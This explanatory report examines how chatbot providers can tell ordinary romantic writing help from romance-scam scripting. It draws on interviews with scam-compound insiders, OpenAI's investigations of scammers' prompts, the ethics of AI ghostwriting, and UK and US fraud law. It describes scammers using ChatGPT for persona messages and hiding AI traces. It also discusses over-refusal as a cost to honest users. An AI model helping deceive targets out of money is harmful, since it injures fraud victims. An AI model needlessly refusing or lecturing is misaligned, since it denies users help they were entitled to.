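# Telling Affectionate Writing Help from Fraud Scripting in AI Usage Policies

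## What lonely users and scammers both ask for

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write romantic messages for anyone who asks, and a growing number of people are asking. *AI chatbots are helping people communicate with dating partners* (Huamani, 2026) describes users who want help with a dating profile, a reply to a match, or a guess at what an odd message meant. A survey cited in *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Blockchain Research Lab, 2026) found that 26 percent of single Americans have used AI in their dating lives. Romance scammers, who feign a romantic attachment to obtain money, want the same help. In a romance-baiting scam, often called "pig butchering", the scammer leads the target into a fake investment. The companies that run the chatbots forbid fraud and permit ordinary writing help, so they have to distinguish scammers from people who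 want help with dating.

Suppose a chatbot receives this request: "A man I matched with says he burned his dinner and is eating cereal instead. Write me a short reply in English, warm and a little teasing." A decent answer would be: "Cereal for dinner? Bold. Next time I'll cook and you can be in charge of the milk."

A shy woman who learned English as an adult might send that request. She likes the man and knows what she would say in her own language, but she worries that her English makes her sound cold. Real users fit this description closely. Constructor University's *Love at first prompt?* reports that Lennart Ante, a professor who studies AI in online dating, interviewed 23 people who had used AI to write profiles or messages and 22 who knew or suspected that a match had. One of the writers was a non-native speaker who wanted matches to judge her personality rather than her phrasing,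 and another called herself "great in person but terrible at texting".

The same request might come from a man in a scam compound, a guarded site where many workers, often trafficked, run online fraud in shifts. The woman in his dating profile does not exist, and his bosses may hurt him if he misses his target. In Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a former compound worker named Okindo described beatings and shocks from electric batons for those who fell short. He also said he used ChatGPT to improvise new approaches, some of them good enough to draw past fraud victims into losing more money.

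Everything in the request is true in both cases. The man did burn his dinner, and the sender did match with him, though the worker used a false profile. The reply also serves both senders equally well, because it is friendly, idiomatic and easy to answer. The cases differ in two facts that the text doesn't show, which are whether the woman in the profile exists and what the sender will want from the man in a month. Such an innocent request is not unusual for a scammer. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that most of the exchanges scammers had with ChatGPT involved fairly simple tasks such as translation.

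### Flirtation, personas and emotional appeals

Lonely users and scammers overlap most clearly in asking for flirtatious messages. People on dating apps paste a match's messages, or screenshots of them, into a chatbot and ask what to write back. Scientific American listed several "wingman apps" built for this, including Rizz and Winggg. Scam workers do nearly the same thing. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed people from inside scam compounds, who described pasting in a target's latest messages, or the whole chat, to get a fitting reply. Managers also shared stored prompts that had worked before. One asked for a translation into Spanish in "a warm affectionate tone", a request that someone with a Spanish-speaking girlfriend might also make.

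Other requests are for a persona, an invented character in whose voice the model writes messages. Novelists want personas, and so do people who want to rehearse a conversation. Fortune (2025) described a game on the dating app Tinder in which users practise pick-up lines on a flirting bot and get a score. The players know they are talking to a bot. A persona becomes a false persona when the sender wants the recipient to believe the character is real. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes scam accounts that asked ChatGPT for replies in the tone of a flirty young woman. Some also supplied her name, education, job, location and hobbies. The biographies typically mentioned that she dabbled in online investment. That detail becomes important later in the scam, but it would look unremarkable in the notes for a short story.

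Emotional appeals try to persuade the recipient to forgive, come back or help. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, gathered 131 public posts, videos and articles about the use of AI between romantic partners, and found people asking for apologies, breakup texts and gentler ways to voice a complaint. They chose the material for variety, so it shows the range of requests better than their frequency. One user felt sorry but could not say so without sounding defensive. Another wanted help only with the wording and wrote, "The feelings are mine." A scammer's appeal expresses feelings the scammer does not have, and it usually leads to a payment. The pretexts OpenAI listed in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) include a financial crisis the target could help cover and a business the target could invest in, though real partners have financial crises and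 businesses too.

### The three stages of a romance scam

A romance scam begins with contact, a stage OpenAI calls the "ping" and Gressel and colleagues call the "hook". The scammer sends a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number, comments on a stranger's post about golf, or runs an advertisement for a dating service. Scammers also use this stage to decide whom to pursue. One trafficked worker told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to learn the target's age, job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, before the team decided whether to continue. Workers drop people who have little money, rarely reply or keep expressing doubts.

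Trust-building follows, and in romance-baiting it lasts for weeks or months. OpenAI calls this stage the "zing", and the researchers call it the "line". The scammer writes every day, shows an interest in whatever interests the target, and tells a made-up life story a little at a time. Victims gave Gressel and colleagues real messages from this stage, and they are dull. In one, a scammer reminds the target to have lunch on time. In another exchange, a scammer asks a man about his dream, hears that he wants to raise a family with someone he loves, and hopes that he will turn out to be "my Mr. Right".

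The next stage is extraction, called the "sting" or "sinker". In a romance-baiting scam, the target joins a fake trading platform, watches a small investment grow, and may withdraw some of the gains, which makes the platform look legitimate. The scammers then press for larger sums. When the target tries to withdraw the money, the scammers invent a fee or a frozen account, and they continue until the target has nothing left or gives up. One victim wrote that they had deposited "80k USDT" (about $80,000 in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar) and couldn't afford the last 40k, and later sent a message that read only "hello?"

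The two sets of names do not match exactly. OpenAI uses "zing" for any strong emotion that makes a target easier to manipulate, including panic over an unpaid bill, and notes that a scammer can produce it in the first message. OpenAI also starts the last stage, the "sting", late. In an operation it named "Date Bait", which targeted young men in Indonesia, victims made a series of growing payments for "tasks" during what OpenAI counted as the zing, and the sting was the final and largest demand. Judged by where the money went, extraction had begun with the first payment.

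Contact and trust-building consist almost entirely of friendly talk. Gressel and colleagues learned from their interviews that compounds give these stages to low-level workers, who must pass a target to senior staff once they have gained the target's trust. A worker who uses a chatbot may therefore never ask it to help request money. Workers do mention their persona's financial success during trust-building, though, and OpenAI found scammers also using ChatGPT in the extraction stage, to translate messages that urged a target to put money into a trading app or explained why a withdrawal needed a fee. But a provider that waits for such messages before acting will already have helped with the weeks of affectionate messages that made them persuasive.

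### Who controls the model, and at what points

A provider is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that runs an AI model and offers it to others. Many people use the provider's own app. Others reach the model through a deployer, a business or person who builds a product on it. For example, Tinder is the deployer of its flirting game, which runs on OpenAI's models. Anthropic calls deployers "operators", and OpenAI calls them "developers".

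A deployer steers the model with a system prompt, standing instructions that the person chatting does not see. The prompt can give the model a name, a manner and a list of subjects to avoid. Much of the content is mundane. Lawfare quoted a line from Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 about when to leave out bullet points and bold type. Anthropic publishes such prompts, while other companies keep theirs private. When instructions conflict, OpenAI wants its models to follow its own rules first, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's.

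Scammers can be deployers too. In Date Bait, OpenAI found that the group held ordinary ChatGPT accounts and was also an API customer, so its own software sent requests directly to the model. The group's advertisements led men to a chatbot instructed to pose as the flirtatious receptionist of a fake dating agency. Because the scammers had given the instruction to flirt once, in advance, no worker had to ask for a warm, teasing reply to each message from the targets.

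A usage policy is a provider's published rules on what its models may be used for, and it binds every user. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers people who use its apps, developers who build on its models, and the end users of what those developers build. If a company builds a dating coach with Claude, the policy binds both the company and the person asking the coach for advice. A rule against fraud only has an effect if the provider applies it, which it can do at several points.

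Training comes first. Before releasing a model, the provider adjusts it with examples and feedback so that it follows reasonable instructions and declines harmful ones. The trained model can then refuse a request, ask a question or help with part of the request, based on the conversation. A content filter is a separate program that works alongside the model and labels messages as allowed or harmful. If it labels a message harmful, it can block a reply or end the session. Providers supply some filters, and deployers can add others to their own products.

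The provider can also ban an account, usually after investigators have pieced together what one user or a group of linked users did over days or months. Investigators may also have information that no conversation contains. In the case described in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026), the first lead came from WhatsApp. OpenAI banned a network of accounts that very likely operated from Cambodia, and said that some of the people using them may have been victims of trafficking.

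Request-level detection means deciding whether to help based on one message or conversation, as a model or a filter does. Account-level detection means deciding based on the behaviour of an account, or of linked accounts, over time. The burnt-dinner request provides almost no evidence on its own, but the account behind it may provide much more, for instance if it sends forty such requests a day about forty different men.

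### Helping a scammer, refusing an honest user

One mistake a provider can make is to help a scammer, which harms a target who never used the chatbot. Losses in romance-baiting scams frequently reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Gressel and colleagues. Help with one joke about cereal, which the worker could have written himself in clumsier English, can't be blamed for the whole of such a loss, but the help adds up over a few months of good-morning and good-night messages.

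The provider can also turn away an honest user. Over-refusal means refusing harmless help or needlessly weakening it, for example by adding a lecture on authenticity or taking out all the flirtation. The shy woman then sends something stiffer than she meant, or nothing. Each such loss is small compared with a stolen pension. The number of these losses for every scammer stopped depends on the base rate, the share of all requests of a given kind that come from scammers.

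When a provider has only the text to go on, a stricter rule helps fewer scammers but refuses more lonely users. If a model declines the burnt-dinner request, it refuses both the shy woman and the scam worker, but the worker can still turn to colleagues, scripts and a translation program.

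## How scam compounds organise romantic conversation and use chatbots

Scam workers can turn to colleagues and scripts for help, and their industry has training courses, personnel departments and monthly targets. Nobody has a firm count of its sites, workers or takings, and the official estimates published in 2026 measure different things.

### Sites, workers and losses

Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. They compiled the list from public sources, undercover conversations on Telegram, reports by charities and the accounts of trafficking victims, and they think many more sites exist. The number of workers is hard to estimate from the number of sites because sites vary so much in size. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR), describes walled compounds of over 500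 acres with their own supermarkets, salons and casinos, and scam teams that work from a single apartment.

OHCHR cites an estimate that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in scam operations. The number comes from other sources (OHCHR's own staff interviewed 19 survivors) and includes managers and people who came willingly, as well as captives. OHCHR still believes that recruiters deceived most of these workers about the job or the conditions. It regards anyone deceived or forced into scamming as a trafficking victim, even if that person agreed to go.

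An earlier report from the same office, covered in UNOG Newsroom's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia*, estimated that criminals might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run scams. Comparing these figures with the 300,000 doesn't show growth, because the earlier figures cover only two countries and exclude people who run scams willingly.

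The largest estimate of losses comes from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, which believes that people in East Asia, South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand lost between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion to scams in 2025 (McPherson, Reuters, July 2026). That is at least three times the estimate for 2023, according to RTHK's *Online scam losses at least tripled to US$114b in 2025* (2026). The total covers all online scams, not just romance scams, and leaves out victims in America and Europe.

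OHCHR quotes lower sums of about $64 billion a year in profits worldwide and $43.8 billion for the industry in the Mekong region, where 74 percent of the compounds are. Worldwide profits of $64 billion are hard to reconcile with regional losses of at least $88 billion. The figures may differ partly because they cover different dates and losses have risen so steeply, but the spread also shows that all of these numbers involve a lot of guesswork.

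American figures are based on complaints filed by victims, which makes them firmer but much too low. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 23,159 complaints of romance and "confidence" fraud, with $929 million in losses, or about $40,000 per complaint. Many romance-baiting cases probably aren't in that category. A man who met a woman on a dating app and then lost his savings on a fake exchange might be counted under cryptocurrency investment fraud instead, which had $7.2 billion in losses. The FBI attributes that fraud largely to South-East Asian groups that use trafficking victims as forced labour, and it lists dating apps among the places where they find targets. It doesn't say how many of the cases involved a romance.

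The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, keeps a separate database. The FTC (2026) says reported losses to romance scams rose by 22 percent in 2025, to $1.48 billion. Its notice prints "million", evidently a slip, since Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* puts the FTC's total for the first nine months alone at over $1 billion. The FTC's figure of $2,020 lost per person must be a median, because in the third quarter the median loss was $2,218, while the average was about $35,000 (about 11,200 people lost $398 million). Half the people who reported a loss therefore lost about $2,000 or less, and a minority lost far more.

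Adding the FBI and FTC totals together could count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies. Both totals are also far below actual losses. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* notes that the FTC, adjusting for unreported fraud, estimated that all consumer fraud in 2024 cost as much as $195.9 billion.

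### What raids and sanctions changed

Governments put much more pressure on the compounds in 2025. In February about 7,000 people came out of compounds along the border between Thailand and Myanmar in just over two weeks, and Thailand disrupted electricity, internet and fuel supplies to the compounds that remained. In October the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on people linked to the Prince Holding Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. The American authorities also indicted the businessman Chen Zhi and seized 127,000 bitcoins, worth $14 billion. Cambodia later arrested and deported Chen. In November South Korea imposed its largest ever sanctions package, against 15 people and 132 entities.

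These measures freed many people and cost some of the bosses a great deal of money, but they don't seem to have reduced scamming. OHCHR reports observers' complaints that compounds reopen or move soon after a raid and replace the freed workers with new recruits. Survivors told OHCHR that managers knew about raids in advance and moved workers to another building, or made them stop work and hide until the inspectors had gone. When the authorities cut off the internet, operators allegedly switched to satellite connections, and dozens of receivers turned up in compounds in Myawaddy, Myanmar.

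By the summer of 2026, the scam industry had relocated more than it had shrunk. The Associated Press (2026) quoted a UNODC analyst on the large sites that authorities had raided: "They were destroyed, but none of the operations stopped." Some scammers had moved into villas and other properties, where Cambodian police find them harder to catch. Others had left the region's old centres for East Timor, Pacific island states and parts of Africa, McPherson reported.

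This dispersal could lead scammers to automate more of the conversation, because a chatbot doesn't need housing or guards. Gressel and colleagues expected that police pressure on large sites would give the gangs a reason to do this.

### How a compound divides up a romance

Gressel and colleagues give the most detailed account of work inside the compounds, based on interviews with 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 were others, including team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, and accepted only people who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to talk. They took notes instead of recording the interviews.

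The evidence comes largely from people who have escaped and come to a charity's attention, and much less from contented scammers who are still at work. This has little effect on what can be learned about how a compound organises its staff, since dozens of people can describe that independently, but it makes claims about how common a practice is less reliable.

The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. Survivors sketched the floor plans, and personnel staff confirmed the numbers. About 260 people (87 percent) worked on contact and trust-building, and the remaining 40 or so handled extraction, management, money laundering and the technical systems. The researchers later apply the 87 percent figure to scam labour in general, which data from a single division cannot support. The basic arrangement does seem widespread, since 127 of the 145 insiders described a systematic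 handover of targets from one group of staff to another.

New workers start with training. A Malaysian survivor recalled ready-made dialogues to copy and paste, and lessons on personality types and on how to give a target "emotional value". Workers open social media accounts using identities that the bosses have bought from data brokers. Workers also receive a persona. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, invested a little now and then, and longed for love. That line of work was chosen because most men wouldn't ask about the details, and a woman with her own income wouldn't seem to be after their money.

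More than one worker may write as the same character, so a target who believes he has spent two months talking to one woman may have been talking to several men. If he asks to see her, the compound can arrange a brief video call using a stand-in or face-swapping software. Workers also steer targets towards encrypted messaging apps, partly because a dating site may soon close the false account. Some urge the target to delete the dating app as proof that the relationship is serious.

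A compound can buy much of the rest from outside suppliers. Delphine Schantz, UNODC's representative for the region, compared the arrangement to corporate franchising, in which separate specialists launder money, traffic people and harvest data for anyone who pays. Building a fake trading site takes far less labour than building trust with a stranger, and one survivor had heard from a team leader that copies of such sites were cheap and easy to get.

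Compounds get that labour by force. OHCHR's interviewees described working 16 to 19 hours a day for a month or more without a day off, and some worked through the night because the people they were scamming lived in other time zones. A Thai survivor had to bring in $9,500 a day, and a Bangladeshi had to sign a contract to earn the company $200,000 in 18 months. Workers who missed their targets ran up fines and debts, and managers beat them or sold them to harsher compounds. Several had to pay thousands of dollars before they could leave. None of the interviewees had received the full salary recruiters promised.

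A scam worker who uses a chatbot to write a tender message may himself be a victim of the organisation that is robbing the recipient. South-East Asian governments accept this in principle. Under guidelines that ASEAN launched in June 2025, member states should not punish trafficking victims for crimes they committed as a direct result of being trafficked, including online scamming. In practice, many survivors go from the compound to a police cell or an immigration centre. A chatbot provider can't determine a user's guilt from a chat log and doesn't need to, because the message does the same harm to the target whether or not the worker was forced to send it. But a worker whose request is refused still has to meet his quota, and has strong reasons to try again with different wording.

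### What workers ask ChatGPT to do

In late 2024, Gressel and colleagues added questions about AI to their interviews. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said that ChatGPT was part of their daily operations, and 30 mentioned reaching it through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Managers had given strict instructions to avoid Chinese models because they feared that the Chinese government was watching.

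The researchers found three routine uses, meaning uses that at least three quarters of the interviewees reported. Workers used chatbots to polish messages, pasting in a rough draft or a stiff machine translation and asking for it to sound like, for example, an upper-class professional. Job applicants ask for much the same thing every day. Workers also used chatbots to translate messages into languages that included Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian, and to draft replies to chats they pasted in.

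Other uses were still experimental, and fewer than 35 percent of interviewees reported them. These included the stored prompts that managers shared. Some compounds also had ChatGPT write many versions of an opening message. In a few trials, one worker kept several conversations going at once while the model drafted the replies. Most people seem to have used ordinary consumer accounts and copied text between two windows, though some groups were starting to connect their own software to a model through an API.

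The interviews show that ChatGPT had become a normal office tool in the compounds the interviewees knew, only about two years after its release. OpenAI's own investigations also suggest this. The result of 34 out of 34 doesn't prove that every compound uses ChatGPT, because the interviewees came through the same few channels and some may have worked for the same bosses.

### Four investigations by OpenAI

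OpenAI can read what workers typed, which gives it evidence that interviewers can't get. Between February 2025 and July 2026 it published four sets of findings relevant to romance scams or the compounds behind them.

The accounts in the February 2025 case appeared to come from Cambodia, and Meta had traced related activity to a newly established compound there. The workers seem to have mainly used Chinese. OpenAI found that they most often asked for short pieces of conversation, usually translated from Chinese into Japanese or English, or from the target's language back into Chinese. They also asked for public comments to leave on strangers' posts, some of which were months or years old, from accounts whose profile pictures showed young women. They only sometimes asked for replies in the voice of a flirtatious woman.

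OpenAI could follow the scams through the translated messages. Within a few days the "woman" would suggest moving to a more private app, perhaps saying she was about to travel somewhere without access to social media. Her messages grew more affectionate, and she made excuses when the man asked for photographs. Later she claimed to have made money from currency or gold, often with the help of a relative who worked in finance. Many attempts failed, with some targets saying they recognised a scam and others asking to be left alone. Other chats discussed payments of thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't see whether anyone had paid.

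OpenAI's October 2025 cases, from networks that probably operated in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, mainly involved false investments, but the methods were close to those of a romance scam. One Cambodian group had ChatGPT write biographies for imaginary investment experts, then pasted in messages from targets and asked for replies in character. Another asked it to translate an entire group discussion from Chinese at once. The target would join a WhatsApp group and find half a dozen invented investors, some keen and some hesitant, talking to one another.

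A scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT for office administration. OpenAI saw requests to organise schedules, draft announcements, manage accounts and assign desks and dormitory places. Some workers asked what penalties people face if caught running online scams. Cambodian groups tried to hide their use of AI by telling the model to leave out em dashes, which many readers now take as a sign of AI writing.

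In the "Date Bait" operation, which OpenAI described in February 2026, a chatbot posing as a receptionist sent Indonesian men to Telegram, where they received both automated replies and messages from human workers using ChatGPT. Once a man seemed to trust the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him for payments, using ChatGPT to write and translate the messages.

Chinese-speaking supervisors used ChatGPT to communicate with Indonesian-speaking workers. It also produced daily reports that listed each target, the staff assigned to him and the sum the scammers hoped to take from him at the end. A few users openly gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice.

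OpenAI thought the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of men at a time and earning thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. Some of the evidence came from internal reports, and workers who face punishment for poor results have reason to exaggerate in them.

The network that OpenAI described in July 2026 was probably based in or near Poipet, a Cambodian border city. It combined romance with fake investments, gambling and threats from fake police officers. A worker might first pose as an admirer and then bring up cryptocurrency. The workers asked the chatbot for the usual conversations and translations, as well as images of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens.

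This case contained the clearest signs of trafficking. Users had ChatGPT create advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals, accommodation and work permits. Others kept records of workers' debts, fines and pay deductions. They also translated discussions about visas and permits, and some conversations mentioned detention and attempts to escape. A request to tally staff fines and debts is much better evidence of a scam compound than a request for a warm reply to a man's message about burning his dinner. Still, OpenAI said it couldn't determine any particular person's circumstances. It also didn't know the total losses, and could only repeat the scammers' own accounts of victims losing thousands of dollars.

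In all four investigations, OpenAI could see the text that passed through its own models, but not the payments, the video calls or the messages that workers wrote without help. It could also describe only the accounts it caught. Someone who used ChatGPT only to translate small talk would be harder to notice than an office manager who listed the company's victims by name, so the published cases may make scammers look more careless than they usually are.

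### How much chatbots add

OpenAI believes that most of the scammers it has caught were fitting AI into methods they already had. In its report on Date Bait, it added that targeted advertisements seem to have been a key driver of engagement. Across the scams and influence campaigns in that report, posts from the same AI-written batch reached tens of thousands of people or almost nobody, depending largely on which account published them. OpenAI has an obvious interest in finding that its product made little difference, but the insiders' evidence supports this finding, since compounds were already polishing, translating and drafting replies before ChatGPT existed.

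Chatbots can do a great deal of harm just by speeding up work that compounds already did. A worker who knows only Chinese can now court a Japanese doctor, and one who used to manage a few clumsy conversations can manage more of them in better prose. UNODC says that AI translation lets criminals pursue victims in many languages at once. But McPherson reported that UNODC also found recruitment advertisements for speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Swedish and several other European languages, so chatbots haven't made language skills worthless. Compounds may want these recruits for phone and video calls, or they may trust a native speaker more.

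Cost is another reason to keep human workers. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model through an API. The researchers give no figures, and the claim is surprising because the product is short text messages. It is more plausible given that captives bring in money that a chatbot would not. Compounds charge them inflated prices for basic goods, sell workers to other compounds and demand ransoms from their families, $30,000 in one of OHCHR's cases.

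At the time of the interviews, the researchers had heard of compounds automating contact, but none that had fully automated trust-building, let alone a whole scam. They expected this to change as prices fell. Chatbots already seemed capable of building trust, because volunteers in the researchers' seven-day experiment trusted a chatbot posing as a person more than they trusted a human partner. However, insiders insisted that senior staff would still handle extracting the money. That stage takes improvisation, and a mistake there wastes weeks of work.

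Date Bait is the best later evidence on that forecast, and it fits fairly well. A chatbot contacted the men, then software and people shared the early trust-building, and human "mentors" took the money. But it is only one operation, and OpenAI itself called the combination unusual. In the Poipet case, five months later, OpenAI described people using ChatGPT to generate and translate messages, much as the Cambodian workers had done in early 2025. UNODC now predicts that criminal groups will adopt AI agents that find and manipulate victims with less human direction.

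Attempts to measure how much money scammers take with AI's help have made little progress. The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of all the losses reported to it. Romance and confidence scams made up only a little over $19 million of that, according to the news site Security Point Break (2026), which is about 2 percent of the FBI's total for such scams. But these figures depend on victims noticing AI, and while they may realise that a face on a video call was fake, they can't tell from a well-written good-night message that a model wrote it. The true share is surely higher, but nobody knows by how much.

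INTERPOL, the international police organisation, gives a much larger number. Its 2026 assessment found that fraud using AI can be up to 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods, according to Particle News' *Interpol and UNODC Sound Alarm on AI-Driven Fraud at Global Vienna Summit*. That figure is an upper limit rather than a typical result. The gangs that adopt AI may also have been richer and better organised already, in which case AI would not account for all of the extra profit. The same caution applies to UNODC's estimate that losses at least tripled between 2023 and 2025. ChatGPT spread through the compounds in those years, but the gangs were also expanding into new countries, and OHCHR attributes much of the industry's profits to the growth of digital and cryptocurrency finance.

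Chatbots also help people recognise scams. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. It estimated that people use ChatGPT this way millions of times a month, which would mean scammers use it at least several hundred thousand times a month. OpenAI also saw ChatGPT correctly identify each of the scam operations it described that October for people who asked, and advise them on how to stay safe.

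## When help with a love letter or an emotional appeal becomes fraud

Both a scam worker and a lonely user may ask a chatbot for an affectionate message they couldn't have written themselves. The lonely user gets ghostwriting of affection, in which the sender is a real person, the feeling or interest is their own, and only the wording comes from the chatbot. Wang and Luppi describe this as a division of labour in which the user does the "feeling labor" and hands over the "articulation labor", the work of turning a feeling into language a partner can receive.

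One person in Wang and Luppi's collection couldn't tell anger from hurt until ChatGPT replied with a question, so the model helped identify the feeling as well as express it. But Wang and Luppi found that users more often wanted words for a feeling they already had.

### Does ghostwriting deceive the recipient?

Some recipients feel that it does. Wang and Luppi quote a wife who learned that ChatGPT had written every card her husband had given her, and every apology, for several months. Another person felt "tricked and betrayed" after answering a partner's AI-written replies with real confidences. Their complaint depends on four premises:

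1. The recipient takes the wording of a personal message as evidence about the sender, for instance of how much the sender cares.
2. If a chatbot chose the words, they are not good evidence of this.
3. The sender knows that the recipient will be misled, and keeps quiet.
4. Knowingly leaving someone with a false belief about something that matters to them is deception.

The premise about evidence has some experimental support. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that people rate a sender as less warm when a label tells them AI helped with the message. The paper suggests this is because people treat unaided warmth as an "honest signal", one that is hard to fake. If an apology comes without help, they assume the remorse was strong enough to produce the words. They may be wrong, since a fluent person can write a lovely apology without feeling very sorry.

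Defenders of ghostwriting point out that people have always borrowed words. A Reddit user quoted by Wang and Luppi compared it to "picking out a nice greeting card". Someone can express real affection in a stranger's words, but everyone knows that the sender of a card didn't write the printed verse, so the recipient isn't misled. Professional letter-writers, who wrote for people who couldn't, are a similar case. The family at home usually knew that their son couldn't write, and they wanted his news.

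Help from friends is a better comparison, because the recipient often doesn't know about it. Plenty of people have shown a friend a match's message and sent back whatever the friend suggested. Battisti (2025), in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, accepts the comparison but uses it to criticize some help from friends too. Battisti argues that a friend or chatbot does no harm by asking questions until you understand your own feelings, but that either one creates the same problem by supplying the lines. Chatbots make the problem more frequent because they are cheap, always available and unlikely to refuse. This position is consistent, though it means finding fault with something most people regard as ordinary friendship.

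Blockchain Research Lab compares AI-written dating messages to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Edmond Rostand's 1897 play in which the eloquent Cyrano writes love letters for the tongue-tied Christian. The comparison supports critics of such messages. Christian's feelings are real, but the woman falls for an eloquence he doesn't have, so she is wrong about what kind of man he is. Someone who lets a chatbot write every message to a match risks misleading them in the same way, at least until they meet.

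The four premises therefore hold in some cases and fail in others. The wife who received the apologies cared who had written them, and her husband let her believe that he had. The man who burned his dinner probably doesn't care who thought of the joke about cereal, and he would be right to conclude from it that the woman likes him.

### A wrong between partners

Battisti doesn't think deception is the main problem. In his example, Jamie pastes messages from a partner, Kia, into ChatGPT during an argument and sends back its replies, which express what Jamie means and end the quarrel. Battisti considers whether Jamie's fault is secrecy, laziness or a lack of commitment, and finds each explanation incomplete. Kia might still be unhappy if Jamie had been open about using ChatGPT. Nobody blames people who make up after a quarrel with hardly any effort. A person who knows they argue badly might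 look for help because the relationship matters to them.

Battisti's own explanation is that partners owe each other some things in person. You can pay a gardener to mow the lawn you agreed to mow, but you can't pay a psychologist to comfort your partner after their sister dies, even if the psychologist would do it better. Battisti says the same of apologies, arguing that the sender has to do the thinking and feeling that produce one. Weirich (2023), in *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*, similarly argues that writing a thank-you note is itself an act of appreciation. Even a letter in the sender's own words can fall short if they wrote it for a former partner and are reusing it.

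Both philosophers accept some kinds of help. Weirich mentions neurodivergent people, who may find it easier to rely openly on a social script, and people who feel unable to express themselves as well as the recipient deserves. Battisti considers grammar checks and translation much less of a problem than drafting, and thinks they could strengthen the relationship of a couple who don't share a first language. Much of what the shy woman wants is help of these kinds.

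His theory also applies less well early in a courtship, because he asks whether a message fits the person the partner has come to know, and two people who matched yesterday barely know each other. Where the theory does apply, telling the partner about the help may not put things right. Wang and Luppi cite an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which a brief disclosure only partly made up for the loss of perceived effort and authenticity. But fraud requires more than disappointing a partner, who has been wronged within a relationship and can object or leave.

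### The legal elements of fraud

Under section 2 of the UK's *Fraud Act 2006*, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to make a gain, cause someone else a loss or expose them to the risk of one. A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the speaker knows that it is or might be. It can be a claim about the speaker's own state of mind, so "I love you" can be a false representation. It can also be implied, as when someone signs a message with a name that isn't theirs.

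Gain and loss, however, cover only money or other property. Someone who lies to win affection, sex or attention may do serious harm without committing fraud. But according to the Home Office's explanatory notes to the *Fraud Act 2006*, intending the gain or loss is enough, even if no money changes hands.

A court decides whether someone acted dishonestly by looking at what the defendant knew or believed and applying the standards of ordinary decent people. The older test also required the defendant to realise that others would consider the conduct dishonest. The Court of Appeal abandoned that requirement in a case described by 2 Bedford Row (2020), a barristers' chambers. A scammer who sincerely believes that rich foreigners deserve to lose their savings has no defence on that ground.

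A script can also be illegal before anyone sends it. The act makes it an offence to possess, make or supply an "article" for use in fraud, and articles include electronic data. One of the Home Office's examples is a computer file of draft letters for "advance fee" frauds, in which the victim pays now for a promised benefit later. A folder of romance scripts would seem to qualify too. But to convict someone of possessing the folder, prosecutors must prove that the person intended somebody to use it in a fraud, so a police trainer could lawfully keep the same scripts. To convict someone of making or supplying it, they must prove either that intention or knowledge that it was designed for fraud.

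In the United States, the federal offence of wire fraud covers schemes carried out by phone or online. Prosecutors must prove a lie or concealment about a material fact, "calculated to deceive another out of money or property", according to a federal appeals court opinion published by FindLaw. According to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Broadens Wire Fraud Liability to Include Fraudulent Inducement* (2025), a fact is material if it bears on what the recipient does or is likely to do.

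American judges have had to decide whether feigned attraction counts as fraud under this law. Pryor (2019), in *United States v. Isaac Feldman*, describes two Miami Beach nightclubs that hired foreign women to pose as tourists, attract customers and persuade them to buy drinks without noticing the exorbitant prices. In an earlier appeal over the same scheme, Thapar (2016), in *United States v. Takhalov*, held that the law doesn't forbid every scheme to lie or trick, because defrauding someone harms them, while deceiving them may not. On this view, a customer who agreed to buy a drink and got it was not defrauded just because the woman had only pretended to like him. Frohock and Jiménez note in a law review article that a concurring opinion in the Feldman case called this reasoning puzzling.

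The Supreme Court has since greatly weakened that defence. In *Kousisis v. United States*, decided in May 2025, it held that wire fraud requires no economic loss. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains that victims may get their money's worth and still suffer an injury, because they spent the money in reliance on lies. The lie must still be material, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *Supreme Court rejects injury requirement for mail and wire fraud* calls the law on that point "deeply unsettled". It is hard to predict how a court would now rule if a man bought an overpriced drink for someone he wrongly thought was interested in him. A romance scam doesn't raise this difficulty, since the target pays because he believes in the relationship, and he gets nothing for his money.

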